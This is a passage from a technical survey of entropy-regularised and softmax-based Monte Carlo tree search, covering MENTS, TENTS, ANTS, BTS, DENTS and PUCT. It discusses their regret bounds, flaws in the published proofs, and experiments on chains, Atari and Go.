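With the extra factor of 3, the difference in soft value is still at least two thirds of the real gap, which leaves room for estimation errors. Expected simple regret then falls like exp(−kn) for some constant k > 0, without the logarithms, because softmax itself gives every action a minimum probability.

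For a gap of 0.1, ten steps and four actions, the limit is about 0.0024. At that temperature, softmax has a probability of about 10⁻¹⁸ of choosing an action whose estimate is 0.1 lower than the best. Nearly all the exploration has to come from the uniform share λ, and the rest of the search is almost greedy. The error bound also weakens as the temperature falls, because the exponent in the inequality that Xiao and colleagues prove for a single soft value is proportional to τ². Lowering τ from 0.1 to 0.0024 makes the exponent about 1,700 times smaller if the other constants stay the same.

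On the modified chain, the condition requires τ ≤ 0.0048, although any τ below about 0.139 works. But a user can't find the true threshold without already knowing the answer, and the original chain needs a higher temperature. There, MENTS found the reward at the end of the chain at τ = 0.15, struggled at 0.1 unless ε was large, and at 0.01 succeeded only with a large ε. On a 20-step chain, a large ε no longer helped at low temperatures, because uniformly random choices reach the end only about once in a million trials. Painter and colleagues avoid this conflict with BTS and DENTS, which recommend actions by their ordinary values.

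### Other regularisers: RENTS and TENTS

Shannon entropy, the measure used so far, is only one way to reward randomness. Dam, D'Eramo and colleagues (2020), in *Convex Regularization in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, replace it with any strongly convex penalty Ω(π) on the policy, so that the value of a state becomes

max over π of Σ π(a) Q(a) − τ Ω(π)

This is the Legendre–Fenchel transform of the penalty, a standard tool of convex optimisation. Its gradient is the policy that attains the maximum, so one formula gives both the backup and the search policy. Adding the uniform share λ turns the policy into a sampling rule that they call E3W. They study two penalties besides the one in MENTS.

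| Search | Penalty Ω(π) | Backup | Search policy before the uniform share |
|---|---|---|---|
| MENTS | Σ π ln π | τ ln Σ exp(Q/τ) | proportional to exp(Q/τ) |
| RENTS | Σ π ln(π/π₀) | τ ln Σ π₀ exp(Q/τ) | proportional to π₀ exp(Q/τ) |
| TENTS | (Σ π² − 1)/2 | a sparse version of the soft maximum | max(Q/τ − θ, 0) |

RENTS uses relative entropy to penalise the policy for moving away from a reference policy π₀, which can be an earlier policy or the output of a neural network. TENTS uses Tsallis entropy, a measure built from squared probabilities. It sets a threshold θ so that the probabilities add up to 1, and every action below the threshold gets zero probability.

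For three actions with values 0.6, 0.5 and 0.1 and a temperature of 0.2, MENTS assigns probabilities of 59%, 36% and 5%, while TENTS assigns 75%, 25% and 0%. The state's value is 0.705 under MENTS and 0.6125 under TENTS, against a true maximum of 0.6. TENTS distorts the value less because its entropy never exceeds 1/2 for any number of actions, while the Shannon entropy used by MENTS can reach ln K for K actions.

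Dam and colleagues bound this distortion for problems with a discount factor γ, where the bonuses of later steps count less. The soft value at the root can differ from the true value, even after unlimited search, by up to

τ ln K / (1 − γ) for MENTS and τ (K − 1) / (2K(1 − γ)) for TENTS

With τ = 0.1, the 18 actions of the full Atari controller and γ = 0.99, the bounds are about 29 and 4.7. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no true value can exceed 100, so an error of 29 is large. The printed bounds place the estimates below the true value, but an entropy bonus can only raise them, as the 2.74 in the modified chain shows. The size of the bounds is still right for these two algorithms.

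The bound for RENTS is too small. Relative entropy can be as large as ln(1/m), where m is the smallest probability in π₀, because the policy may put all its probability on the least likely action. RENTS can therefore underestimate values by up to τ ln(1/m) per step. Dam and colleagues subtract ln K from ln(1/m), which would make the penalty zero whenever π₀ is uniform, so their claim that RENTS has a smaller error than MENTS does not follow.

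The exponential convergence of MENTS also extends to every strongly convex penalty, up to the same logarithmic factors. As with MENTS, the search converges to the best action for the regularised objective.

Their bounds on cumulative regret at the root, for values between −1 and 0, are

τ ln K + nK/τ + O(n / ln n) for MENTS

τ(K − 1)/K + nk/2 + O(n / ln n) for TENTS

where k is the number of actions to which TENTS gives a positive probability. A trial can lose at most 1, so any algorithm whatsoever has a regret of at most n. The MENTS bound exceeds n whenever τ is below K. With τ = 0.1 and 18 actions it is 180n. The TENTS bound falls below n only if k = 1, that is, if TENTS has already settled on a single action.

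When τ is above K, the MENTS bound drops below n, but it is false in that range. With two arms worth 0 and −1 and τ = 100, softmax pulls the worse arm 49.75% of the time, so regret is about n/2, while the bound is 0.02n plus terms that grow more slowly than n. The proof discards a term as large as n times the largest absolute value, on the grounds that the values are negative. These results therefore do not support the paper's conclusion that Tsallis entropy limits regret in problems with many actions. Linear regret is expected at a fixed temperature anyway, and it matters little for planning.

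*A Unified Perspective on Value Backup and Exploration in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Dam, D'Eramo and colleagues, 2022) later put Shannon entropy, Tsallis entropy and the power-mean backup into a single family with one tunable parameter. A value of 1 gives Shannon entropy and 2 gives Tsallis entropy.

### ANTS: setting the entropy instead of the temperature

The right temperature can change even within one episode. In *Planning and Learning Using Adaptive Entropy Tree Search*, Kozakowski, Pacek and Miłoś (2021) let the user choose the average entropy of the search policies in the tree, and their algorithm, ANTS, finds the temperature that produces it. An entropy of ln 3, about 1.1, means the search spreads over roughly three actions per node, whatever the scale of the rewards.

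At regular intervals, ANTS solves for the temperature τ at which the softmax policies of the tree's nodes have the target average entropy. A solution always exists because the average entropy is zero at very low temperatures and reaches its maximum at very high ones. ANTS then smooths τ over time and recomputes every value in the tree with the new temperature.

ANTS also subtracts τ ln K from each soft value, which turns the backup into

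V̂(s) = τ ln((1/K) Σ exp(Q̂(s, a)/τ))

Without this change, Kozakowski and colleagues saw the search go ever deeper along a single path, because the entropy bonuses kept inflating its value. They argue that the subtraction does not change the optimal policy because it does not depend on the action. This holds when all paths contain the same number of decisions, but not on the chains. At τ = 1, the new backup gives continuing a value of 0.71 on both the original and modified chains. ANTS would therefore stop immediately on both, which is correct only on the modified chain.

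Kozakowski and colleagues prove that E2W keeps its convergence rate in a softmax bandit with a changing temperature, provided the temperature converges at a rate of at least 1/ln t. They do not prove this for tree search. Setting a target entropy also does not ensure that the final temperature is low enough for the action with the highest soft value to have the highest true value.

### Experiments on synthetic trees

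Xiao and colleagues tested MENTS on trees whose branches have random values. A leaf's mean payoff is the sum of the values on the path to it, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. Each result averages 25 runs. With 100 actions and a depth of one, UCT found the best action faster than MENTS. With eight or ten actions and a depth of four or five, MENTS had much lower simple regret. On the largest tree, with 8⁵ = 32,768 leaves, UCT still had not found the best action in some runs after 100,000 trials. This fits the theory, because the soft backup cannot help when there are no nodes below the root. A NeurIPS reviewer found it strange that UCT's error stopped falling on the largest tree and was not satisfied with the explanation.

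Dam and colleagues repeated the test with two to sixteen actions, depths of one to five, and τ = 0.1 for every algorithm. They had to guess the noise level at the leaves and settled on a standard deviation of 0.05, which reproduced the earlier results. MENTS and RENTS became slower as the trees grew, and their final values were far from the true ones. TENTS converged faster than the others in almost every tree, and its final value was close to the true one. UCT had the lowest cumulative regret.

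### Atari, and the effect of tuning

In the Atari experiments, a pretrained neural network supplied the values of new leaves and the game emulator supplied the dynamics, so the search planned with an exact model but estimated values.

Xiao and colleagues compared MENTS with a PUCT search on five games, using 500 trials per move. MENTS scored 1,503 to PUCT's 656 on Space Invaders and 18,336 to 16,010 on Q*bert. It led by 5% on Breakout, which they classed as a significant improvement, and trailed by 15% on BeamRider, which they classed as similar. The reviewers noted that the table had no standard errors and that the results' sensitivity to τ was untested.

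Dam and colleagues compared the algorithms on 22 games, with 512 trials per move and 100 random seeds. TENTS was statistically level with the best algorithm on all 22 games, MENTS on 17, RENTS on 16 and PUCT on 6. They write that TENTS had the highest score on every game, but it had the highest average on 7, and RENTS had it on 10. The comparison with PUCT is uneven because they chose the best temperature for each algorithm and game but kept PUCT's exploration constant at 0.1.

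When Kozakowski and colleagues tuned every method with the same computing budget, the ranking reversed. With 100 trials per move, PUCT averaged higher than MENTS on 17 of 21 games and higher than TENTS on 18. The table shows average scores on four games that appear in both studies.

| Game | Dam and colleagues: PUCT | MENTS | TENTS | Kozakowski and colleagues: PUCT | MENTS | TENTS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
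| Bank Heist | 476 | 622 | 631 | 680 | 543 | 472 |
| Demon Attack | 580 | 1,045 | 1,113 | 55,947 | 49,952 | 45,960 |
| Space Invaders | 778 | 833 | 823 | 4,630 | 2,043 | 2,024 |
| Wizard of Wor | 685 | 1,211 | 1,231 | 11,834 | 7,063 | 8,030 |

The two studies also used different networks and budgets, so tuning may not explain the whole reversal. Even so, the later study leaves little reason to think that entropy regularisation alone beats a well-tuned PUCT.

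ANTS did much better than MENTS and TENTS, and about as well as PUCT. Kozakowski and colleagues removed its components one at a time and found that how it initialises the values of new leaves mattered most. MENTS and TENTS start from the difference between the network's action values and its state value, divided by a temperature. These starting values rank the actions in a state but don't indicate how good the state is. ANTS uses the network's action values unchanged. Part of the weakness of MENTS in these tests may come from its starting values rather than the soft backup.

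In a harder test, the network started untrained and learned from the values the search produced, with only 30 trials per move. MENTS and TENTS failed completely, PUCT learned slowly and unsteadily, and ANTS improved throughout and finished ahead. Since ANTS only tied with PUCT when both used the same trained network, Kozakowski and colleagues suspect that its advantage came from producing better training data. Setting the entropy instead of the temperature also made the scores less sensitive to the exact value chosen. Their variance across settings was half as large with Shannon entropy and less than an eighth as large with Tsallis entropy.

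### Gridworlds and Go

Painter and colleagues later tested MENTS, RENTS and TENTS on Frozen Lake and a sailing problem. MENTS did well in Frozen Lake, a grid with holes and a single rewarded goal. A hole ends the episode and offers no entropy, so MENTS learned to avoid holes before any trial had reached the goal. But at medium temperatures, MENTS and TENTS wandered around the grid to collect entropy before going to the goal, and at high temperatures they ignored the goal. In the sailing problem, where every step already gives useful feedback, the entropy bonus slightly hurt MENTS and TENTS, and RENTS tended to pick a direction and keep to it regardless of the penalty. The best temperature for MENTS was ten thousand times higher in sailing (10) than in Frozen Lake (0.001).

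Painter and colleagues also held a Go tournament on the full 19 × 19 board, with a strong public network and five seconds per move. They first had to replace the soft backup, which passed noise in the network's evaluations up the tree. The new versions backed up average rewards and tracked entropy separately. They won all 50 games against the original MENTS, 47 of 50 against the original RENTS and 40 of 50 against the original TENTS. The improved versions still lost to PUCT over 100 games each, with RENTS winning 43, MENTS 29 and TENTS 16, although they ran between three and five times as many trials per move as PUCT.

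## Softmax selection with ordinary values: BTS and DENTS

In MENTS, a single temperature sets both how randomly the search picks actions and how much the agent is rewarded for acting randomly. A temperature high enough to explore the original D-chain therefore leads to the wrong recommendation on the modified one. Painter and colleagues separate these two effects in BTS and DENTS, which still draw actions from a softmax but recommend them by reward alone.

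### The two algorithms

Boltzmann Tree Search (BTS) selects actions as MENTS does, with a softmax over the estimates Q̂ and a small share λ of uniformly random choices, here λ = min(1, ε / ln(e + N(s))). The difference is in the backup, which uses an ordinary maximum:

Q̂(s, a) = R(s, a) + Σ (N(s′) / N(s, a)) V̂(s′), summing over the next states s′ seen so far

V̂(s) = max over a of Q̂(s, a)

As in MENTS, the fraction weights each next state by how often it followed the action. When the search ends, BTS recommends the root action with the highest Q̂.

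After the four trials of the two-step problem, BTS estimates left at 0.6 and right at 0.9, whatever the temperature. At τ = 2, its next trial has only a 54% chance of going right, so the search is close to random, but BTS still recommends right. At the same temperature, MENTS eventually gives left the higher estimate, because its estimates include the entropy bonus.

Decaying Entropy Tree Search (DENTS) keeps the entropy bonus but confines it to the search policy. It uses the same maximum backup as BTS and keeps a second record, H(s, a), of how random the search's own choices would be after taking a. For each state, the program adds the entropy of its current search policy there to the average H of the actions, weighted by how likely the policy is to take them. H(s, a) is then the average of these numbers over the next states. The softmax part of the search policy becomes proportional to

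exp((Q̂(s, a) + β(N(s)) H(s, a)) / τ)

where β is a function that the user chooses. In most of the experiments it is β₀ / ln(e + N(s)) for a constant β₀, so the bonus fades slowly as visits accumulate. With β = 0, DENTS is BTS. With β fixed at τ, it searches almost exactly as MENTS does, as Painter and colleagues confirmed on the 10-chain and on Frozen Lake, but it still recommends actions by their ordinary values. MENTS can therefore go wrong on the modified chain even though its way of exploring is sound.

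### An exponential bound at any temperature

Painter and colleagues prove that for BTS at any temperature τ > 0, and for DENTS with any bounded β, there are constants C and k > 0 such that after n trials

E[simple regret] ≤ C exp(−kn)

The regret here is for the whole recommended policy. The bound has the same form as BRUE's and does not need the condition τ ≤ Δ / (3H ln K) that MENTS requires. The proof has four steps.

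1. Rewards are bounded, so the estimates are too. At a fixed temperature, the search policy therefore gives every action a probability of at least some η > 0, whatever the search has seen so far.
2. After N visits to a state, the search has tried each action at least ηN/2 times, except with probability at most 2 exp(−η²N/2). The same argument works for each possible next state, with its transition probability p in place of η.
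3. The induction starts at the horizon, where all values are zero. If the estimates for the next states are accurate except with exponentially small probability, so is Q̂, because the observed frequencies of the next states also converge. If every Q̂ in a state is within δ of the truth, the largest of them is within δ of the true maximum, so V̂ is accurate as well.
4. Once every Q̂ at the root is within half the smallest gap of its true value, the program recommends the best action.

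The maximum in the third step avoids UCT's drift for the same reason the soft backup in MENTS does. One inequality in the printed version of this step is in the wrong direction when δ is larger than half the smallest gap, but the argument about the maximum does not depend on it.

### Uniform sampling satisfies the same theorem

The proof uses the softmax formula only in its first step, to show that every action's probability is at least η. Uniform sampling over all K actions also has such a lower bound, η = 1/K, so with the same maximum backup it satisfies the same theorem. No rule can have a higher lower bound, so the proof gives uniform sampling a better k than softmax at any temperature. The theorem is therefore not evidence that softmax is a good way to explore.

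This is consistent with the earlier finding that uniform sampling can fail in a tree. That search averaged the rewards it found, so its own bad choices affected the estimates. With a maximum backup, uniform sampling only has to find the good endings. In the two-step problem, about a quarter of its trials end at the reward of 0.9, so the chance of missing it in all n trials is about (3/4)ⁿ.

The minimum probability that softmax gives an action falls quickly as the temperature drops. If the estimated values of two actions can differ by up to 1, softmax gives the worse one a probability of at least 27% at τ = 1, 0.005% at τ = 0.1 and about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ at τ = 0.01. The uniform share λ/K is much larger than that last figure at any realistic budget, but it shrinks to zero as the visits grow, so it cannot serve as a constant lower bound in the proof.

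Depth makes this worse because the proof shrinks k at every layer. Converting a bound in terms of an action's visits into one in terms of its state's visits multiplies k by η/2, and random transitions multiply it by a further p/2. With two actions, deterministic transitions and η = 1/2, ten layers multiply k by (1/4)¹⁰, or about one in a million. With four actions, η = 1/4 and next states that each have probability 1/2, the factor is (1/32)¹⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁵. At τ = 0.1 and η = 0.005%, ten deterministic layers give about 10⁻⁴⁶. The bound also weakens each time the proof divides the allowed error between the transition frequencies and the values.

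Some of this is slack in the proof. On a chain of ten coin flips, a trial actually misses the end with probability 1 − 1/1024, so the error falls like exp(−n/1024). But a tighter proof would not remove the exponential dependence on depth, because if only one path leads to the best reward and the search has no hint of where it is, a trial finds it with probability η^H. "Consistent at any temperature" therefore means only that the search eventually finds the best path.

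### Softmax on the original chain

The original 10-chain shows what the temperature does in a case where UCT fails. Stopping at once gives 0.9, each later stop gives 0.1 less, and only an agent that continues ten times gets the 1. Suppose BTS has tried every stopping action and has never reached the end. Its estimates have then settled. At each of the first nine steps, stopping is worth 0.1 more than continuing, because the best reward the search knows of further on is the next stop. At the tenth step, both actions have an estimate of 0. Ignoring the uniform share, a trial reaches the end with probability

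½ · (1 / (1 + exp(0.1/τ)))⁹

| Search policy | Chance of continuing at each of the first nine steps | Expected trials to reach the end |
|---|---|---|
| Coin flips | 50% | 1,024 |
| Softmax, τ = 1 | 47.5% | about 1,600 |
| Softmax, τ = 0.1 | 26.9% | about 270,000 |
| Softmax, τ = 0.05 | 11.9% | about 410 million |

At every temperature, softmax takes longer than flipping a coin to reach the end of the chain, and it approaches the speed of coin flipping only when the temperature is so high that softmax ignores the values. The chain's rewards favor the wrong action at every step, so a rule that follows them more closely does worse. But one trial that reaches the end is enough, because the maximum backup carries the reward of 1 to the root in a single pass, and BTS recommends continuing from then on.

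Softmax still does far better than UCT here because it selects actions at random, not because of its backup. The lower bound for UCT relies only on the fact that, until the search has seen the reward of 1, the estimate for continuing is at least 1/D below the reward for stopping. This also holds with maximum backups, so UCT would be just as slow with them. Under UCT, the number of visits required at each node is exponential in the number required at the node below it. A random rule can pass all ten nodes in one trial, so each extra step multiplies the expected number of trials by a constant factor (2 for a fair coin flip).

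*Exponential Speedups by Rerooting Levin Tree Search* (2024) gives a similar comparison for a different kind of search, which expands nodes in an order set by a policy. With a uniform policy, this search needs at most (D + 1) · 2^D steps on the D-chain (11,264 for D = 10), which is exponentially faster than UCT and the AlphaZero rule.

The experiments of Painter and colleagues are consistent with this. UCT never got more than 0.9 on the 10-chain, whatever its exploration constant. BTS found the reward of 1 when either the temperature or ε was high. At ε = 10, one of the values used in these tests, the formula for λ stays at 1 until a node has had about 22,000 visits, so until then BTS chooses actions uniformly at random. BTS failed on the 20-chain, where uniform random choice needs about a million trials and softmax at τ = 1 needs about 1.7 million.

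DENTS can solve the 20-chain because its entropy bonus pushes the search along the chain. Stopping leaves no further choices, so H is zero for stopping and positive for continuing. Painter and colleagues succeeded with τ = 0.5 and β₀ = 10. At a node with 1,000 visits, β is then about 1.45. If the search still chose evenly at all later nodes, H for continuing would be about 1.39 and the bonus about 2.0, while stopping is better by only 0.05 in real reward. Softmax would continue with a probability of 98%. They set ε to 0.01 because uniformly random choices mostly end the trial early on a long chain. With the smaller default β₀ = τ, DENTS made slow progress at best. The bonus works on this chain because the reward lies where the search has the most choices left. If the reward lay behind an early stop, the bonus would steer the search away from it.

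Another chain in the same paper shows that a consistent search can still be slow. After D steps the agent must choose between a state worth 1 and a long sequence of free choices worth 0. At a high temperature, MENTS prefers the free choices and ends with a regret of 1. At a low temperature, its chance of reaching the end of the chain is below 2^(−D) per trial, so it needs exponentially many trials. Painter and colleagues present this as a failure of MENTS at every temperature. BTS avoids the regret of 1 but still needs exponentially many trials, because continuing never looks better than stopping until the search has found the state worth 1.

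Softmax beats uniform sampling when the values along the way are a useful guide. If continuing had looked 0.1 better than stopping at all ten steps, softmax at τ = 0.1 would have reached the end in about 23 trials, compared with 1,024 for uniform sampling. UCT also does well on such problems.

### Frozen Lake and sailing

Painter and colleagues ran BTS and DENTS on the same two problems as MENTS, Frozen Lake (sparse rewards) and sailing (dense rewards). They tuned the parameters on one Frozen Lake map and tested on another. For sailing, they changed the starting wind between tuning and testing. Each result is an average over 25 runs.

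The Frozen Lake grid measured 8 × 12, and the only reward was 0.99^t for reaching the goal after t steps. DENTS did about as well as MENTS. BTS came next and kept improving its policy for longer than UCT did. Until a trial reaches the goal, every value estimate in BTS is zero, so softmax chooses actions uniformly at random. DENTS and MENTS already learn to avoid the holes in this phase.

After the first success, softmax keeps testing alternatives. At the tuned temperature of 0.1, it is only about 2.6 times as likely to choose an 18-step route (worth 0.83) as a 30-step route (worth 0.74) where the two diverge. The maximum backup keeps the value of the best route, so these detours don't harm the estimates. On a smaller map with ε = 1, BTS and DENTS reached the goal at every temperature tested, unlike MENTS.

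In the sailing problem, UCT did well, and BTS and DENTS performed about as well. The best temperature for BTS was 10 here and 0.1 in Frozen Lake, a hundredfold difference, compared with a ten-thousandfold difference for MENTS. Painter and colleagues noticed that the best temperature tended to have the same order of magnitude as the optimal value at the root, which suggests a way to choose the temperature.

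BTS differs from UCT in both its backup and its search policy, so these tests do not show how much softmax contributes. The comparison did not include UCT or uniform search with maximum backups, either of which would have separated the two effects.

### Speed: the alias method

Random selection also has a computational advantage. UCT and PUCT choose the action with the highest score, and the scores change with every visit, so the program has to compute all K scores at every node on the path. A softmax rule instead samples an action from a distribution, and the program can prepare samples in advance.

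The standard technique is the alias method. Suppose four actions have probabilities of 50%, 25%, 15% and 10%. The program gives each action a column that holds 25%, then fills the empty space in the columns for actions 3 and 4 with the extra 25% from action 1.

| Column | Own action | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | action 1, 100% | none |
| 2 | action 2, 100% | none |
| 3 | action 3, 60% | action 1, 40% |
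| 4 | action 4, 40% | action 1, 60% |

To draw an action, the program picks a column at random and then makes one weighted coin flip inside it. Action 1 comes up with probability (1 + 0.4 + 0.6)/4, which is 50%, as required. Building the table takes time proportional to K, but the time per draw doesn't depend on the number of actions. Painter and colleagues rebuild the table after every K visits to a node, so the average time per visit stays constant as K grows.

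Between updates, the search samples from a slightly outdated distribution. This matters little because sampling still varies the actions. UCT could not use outdated scores this way, because it would pick the same action until the next update.

If a trial passes through H nodes, n trials of UCT take on the order of nHK operations. BTS with alias tables takes n(H log K + K), where the log K factor comes from keeping track of the maximum, and a version that averages rewards takes n(H + K). An empty 19 × 19 Go board has K = 362 legal moves, counting a pass, so for a path 20 moves deep, HK is 7,240 and H + K is 382. These figures exclude the neural network evaluation that both rules need for every new position.

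Painter and colleagues also expect random selection to make better use of parallel threads, because fewer threads compete for the same node. In their example, which has two arms with rewards of 0 and 1, a UCB rule pulls the worse arm 20 times in the first 1,000 pulls and 9 times in the next 4,000, while softmax at τ = 1 pulls it about 270 times in every 1,000.

### The Go tournament

BTS and DENTS narrowly beat PUCT in the Go tournament, while the improved versions of MENTS, RENTS and TENTS lost to it. DENTS won 58 of its 100 games against PUCT. For BTS, the text gives 57 wins, but the table of results adds up to 58. BTS and DENTS drew 50–50 with each other, so the entropy bonus made no visible difference.

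A score of 58 out of 100 is weak evidence by itself, since the 95% interval runs from 48% to 68%. Pooling the two matches gives about 58% of 200 games, with an interval from 51% to 65%. The tuning may also have helped the softmax algorithms a little. Painter and colleagues tuned each one in small tournaments on a 9 × 9 board, but copied PUCT's parameters from KataGo, a strong open-source Go program, and AlphaGo Zero. However, they used KataGo's networks unchanged, which may have favored PUCT because those networks were trained with it.

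The players had equal time per move, in which PUCT averaged 1,054 trials, DENTS 4,677 and BTS 5,375, about five times as many as PUCT. Painter and colleagues conclude that the softmax algorithms' advantage in Go comes from the alias method and the extra trials. As evidence, they cite a match in which KataGo beat BTS 31–19 when each had 1,600 trials per move.

That match is hard to interpret because the opponent was KataGo, not their own PUCT program. At 1,600 trials, the PUCT program scored 35 of 100 against KataGo on the full board and 61 of 100 on the 9 × 9 board. BTS scored 38%, but Painter and colleagues do not give the board size. If the match was on the full board, BTS and PUCT were about equally strong per trial, and the extra trials would explain why BTS won at equal time. If it was on the small board, BTS was much weaker per trial. A match between BTS and PUCT at equal trials would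 have shown whether BTS was weaker.

The tuned settings also leave little softmax exploration. Painter and colleagues scored games as 100 or −100 and lowered the temperature in BTS as 1/√N(s). At a node with 100 visits, τ is therefore 0.1, and softmax is e¹⁰ (about 22,000) times less likely to choose a move whose average is one point below the best (half a percentage point in winning chances). About 22% of the choices at such a node come from a separate term that samples directly from the network's prior policy, and 0.02% are uniformly random. The remaining choices almost always go to the move with the best average. The result is good evidence that a search can explore with little computation by sampling from a trained network's policy, but it is not much evidence about how well softmax over values explores.

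### Why averages beat maxima in Go

For the tournament, Painter and colleagues replaced the maximum backup of BTS and DENTS with average rewards because it passed on the network's noise. They replaced the soft backup of MENTS for the same reason.

Suppose ten moves are all worth 0 and the network's estimates of them have independent errors with a standard deviation of 5 points. The largest of the ten estimates is then 7.7 points too high on average. The mean of the ten is correct on average and has a standard deviation of 1.6. *HAVER* (2024), which studies how to estimate the largest of several means, notes that the bias of the maximum can be large when there are few samples or many options. A Go search has both near its leaves. At the opponent's nodes the search takes a minimum, which is biased in the other direction, but the two biases only partly cancel because the search examines some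 moves much more thoroughly than others.

Averaging also dilutes a single bad evaluation. A position that the network overrates by 20 points changes the average of 1,000 trials by 0.02. A maximum backup can pass the full 20 points to the root until the search has examined enough replies to correct the error.

This problem does not arise in the theorem, because Painter and colleagues assume noiseless rewards and the search eventually follows every path to the horizon, where values are known exactly. A Go search stops long before the end of the game and relies on the network. The same difference explains why backups close to the maximum worked well in planning competitions, where simulations produced real rewards.

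The evidence for averaging is weaker for BTS and DENTS than for MENTS. The averaging versions' margin was 31–19 for BTS and only 26–24 for DENTS, though Painter and colleagues write that they were universally better.

In theory, averaging rewards at a fixed temperature can lead the search to the wrong action. If one action gives 2 and the other gives 0, softmax at temperature 1 picks the better action 88% of the time, so the average reward tends to 1.76 instead of 2. With nine such choices in a row, where the wrong action at any of them gives 0, the average at the start falls below 0.64. The search will then choose a certain reward of 1 over the path to 2, however many trials it runs. For every fixed temperature there is a problem on which averaging fails in this way.

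The remedy is to let the temperature fall to zero, so that the search eventually chooses the best action almost every time. Painter and colleagues sketch a proof that BTS with averages is then consistent, and so is DENTS if β also falls to zero. But the floor η disappears along with the temperature, and they give no exponential bound, so the theorem does not cover the program that beat PUCT.

Rémi Coulom's original Monte Carlo tree search already used an intermediate backup. According to *AlphaZeroES* (2024), it starts by averaging and moves towards the minimum and maximum as the number of simulations grows. This reduces noise when a node has few visits and removes the effect of old bad choices once it has many.

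### Later work

*Boltzmann-based Exploration for Robust Decentralized Multi-Agent Planning* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) extends DENTS to teams. Each agent searches its own tree, periodically tells the others which plans it is likely to follow, and scores a plan by how much it adds to the team's result. Agents use the DENTS selection rule with a temperature and an entropy weight that both fall to zero. Backups use an average that gives recent trials more weight, because the other agents keep changing their plans.

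For this algorithm, CB-MCTS, they state a simple regret bound of C exp(−kn / ln n). They compare it with a slower bound for the same kind of search with UCT selection and conclude that softmax is exponentially faster. The comparison does not prove this, because both are upper bounds. The bounds are also hard to reconcile with the backup. If each trial counts γ times as much as the one after it, an action's effective number of visits never exceeds 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 for γ = 0.99. When payoffs are noisy, the averages then keep fluctuating however long the search runs, so the error need not go to zero.

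The experiments are more useful because both algorithms use the same kind of backup and differ mainly in how they select actions. On a 10-chain with two agents, the softmax search found the best plan in far fewer trials than UCT selection. In a Frozen Lake with two goals, where the team scores only once for each goal, the softmax search reached both goals up to 40% more often. Its performance dropped substantially without the entropy bonus.

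In the third test, which had dense rewards, a team of vehicles had to pass close to as many of 200 oil rigs as possible on a limited travel budget. The version without entropy did best, 5–10% ahead of UCT selection. Painter and colleagues had seen the same split between sparse and dense rewards in their gridworlds. They advised using DENTS when rewards come late or the problem has traps, and BTS or UCT when feedback is plentiful.

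## Where the two rules meet: PUCT, learned priors and Gumbel search

The softmax algorithms that narrowly beat PUCT at Go drew many of their moves from a trained network's prior policy, and PUCT scales its bonus by the same prior. When a network guides both searches, they differ much less than UCT and softmax do in a plain bandit. A prior also allows a new kind of guarantee, that the recommended action is on average at least as good as an action drawn from the prior, even after two trials.

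### What PUCT's visit counts approximate

PUCT began as a handcrafted heuristic, but Grill, Altché and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization*, showed that its visit counts approximately solve an optimisation problem. Take a node with K actions and N visits, and write N(a) for the visits to action a, q(a) for its current estimated value, π₀(a) for its prior and c for the constant c_puct. Define

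π̂(a) = (1 + N(a)) / (K + N) and τ_N = c√N / (K + N)

Here π̂(a) is the share of visits that action a has received, with one extra visit per action to avoid dividing by zero. The PUCT score then becomes

q(a) + τ_N π₀(a) / π̂(a)

Now consider the policy y that maximises

Σ y(a) q(a) − τ_N Σ π₀(a) ln(π₀(a) / y(a))

The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, or relative entropy, KL(π₀, y), with the prior as its first argument. It penalises y for moving away from the prior. The derivative of the objective with respect to y(a) is q(a) + τ_N π₀(a) / y(a). With the visit shares in place of y, this is exactly the PUCT score, so PUCT gives each new visit to the action whose increased share would raise the objective fastest.

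At the best policy all these rates are equal, since otherwise moving probability from one action to another would help. Calling the common rate α and solving for y gives

y(a) = τ_N π₀(a) / (α − q(a))

where α is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. An action with more than its optimal share of visits has a score below α, and one with less has a score above α. PUCT therefore never picks an action that already has more than its optimal share.

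If the optimal policy stayed fixed, each visit share would be within (K − 1)/(K + N) of it. In a real search the optimal policy changes, because the estimates q change and τ_N falls roughly as c/√N. The result also takes q as given, so it doesn't show that the search finds the best action. On the D-chain, PUCT closely follows a policy that is optimal only for the wrong value estimates.

### How the solution differs from a softmax

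The entropy-regularised search RENTS uses the same KL divergence with its arguments swapped, KL(y, π₀). The resulting policy is a softmax weighted by the prior, proportional to π₀(a) exp(q(a)/τ).

For a node with three actions, 100 visits and c = 1, τ_N is 0.097. Suppose the value estimates stay fixed and the prior favours the worst action.

| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated value | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
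| Prior | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| PUCT's visits | 68 | 23 | 9 |
| Exact solution with KL(π₀, y) | 68.1% | 22.7% | 9.2% |
| Softmax solution with KL(y, π₀) | 64.5% | 34.5% | 0.9% |

PUCT's visits match the exact solution to within about a percentage point. The softmax gives the two good actions similar shares but gives the bad one a tenth as much. After 10,000 visits, the exact solution still gives action 3 about 1%, while the softmax gives it about 5 × 10⁻²².

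Grill and colleagues show that UCT's visit counts also track the solution to a problem of this form, with a third penalty. The table compares the three for an action whose estimate is Δ below the best, when N is large. The softmax entries use the same falling temperature as in PUCT.

| Rule | Penalty | Optimal policy | Share for an action with gap Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCT with a prior | 2 − 2 Σ √(π₀ y) | τ² π₀ / (α − q)² | c² π₀ ln N / (N Δ²) |
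| PUCT | KL(π₀, y) | τ π₀ / (α − q) | c π₀ / (√N Δ) |
| Softmax with a prior | KL(y, π₀) | proportional to π₀ exp(q/τ) | of order exp(−Δ√N / c) |

If a search samples its actions from these policies, the sum of the PUCT shares over all future visits grows without limit, so the search keeps returning to every action with a positive prior. The softmax shares have a finite sum, so a search that samples from them can permanently abandon a good action, like a bandit player whose softmax temperature falls too fast.

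*Variance-Aware Prior-Based Tree Policies for Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Weichart, 2025) reverses the derivation. It starts from any bonus of a suitable form, finds the penalty that the bonus implies, and inserts the prior to get a new selection rule. Applied to a bonus that accounts for how much an action's results vary, this method gives a PUCT-like rule whose main term also contains the measured standard deviation. In Weichart's experiments, the rules with variance matched or beat their counterparts without it and needed no extra computation.

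### Using the exact solution

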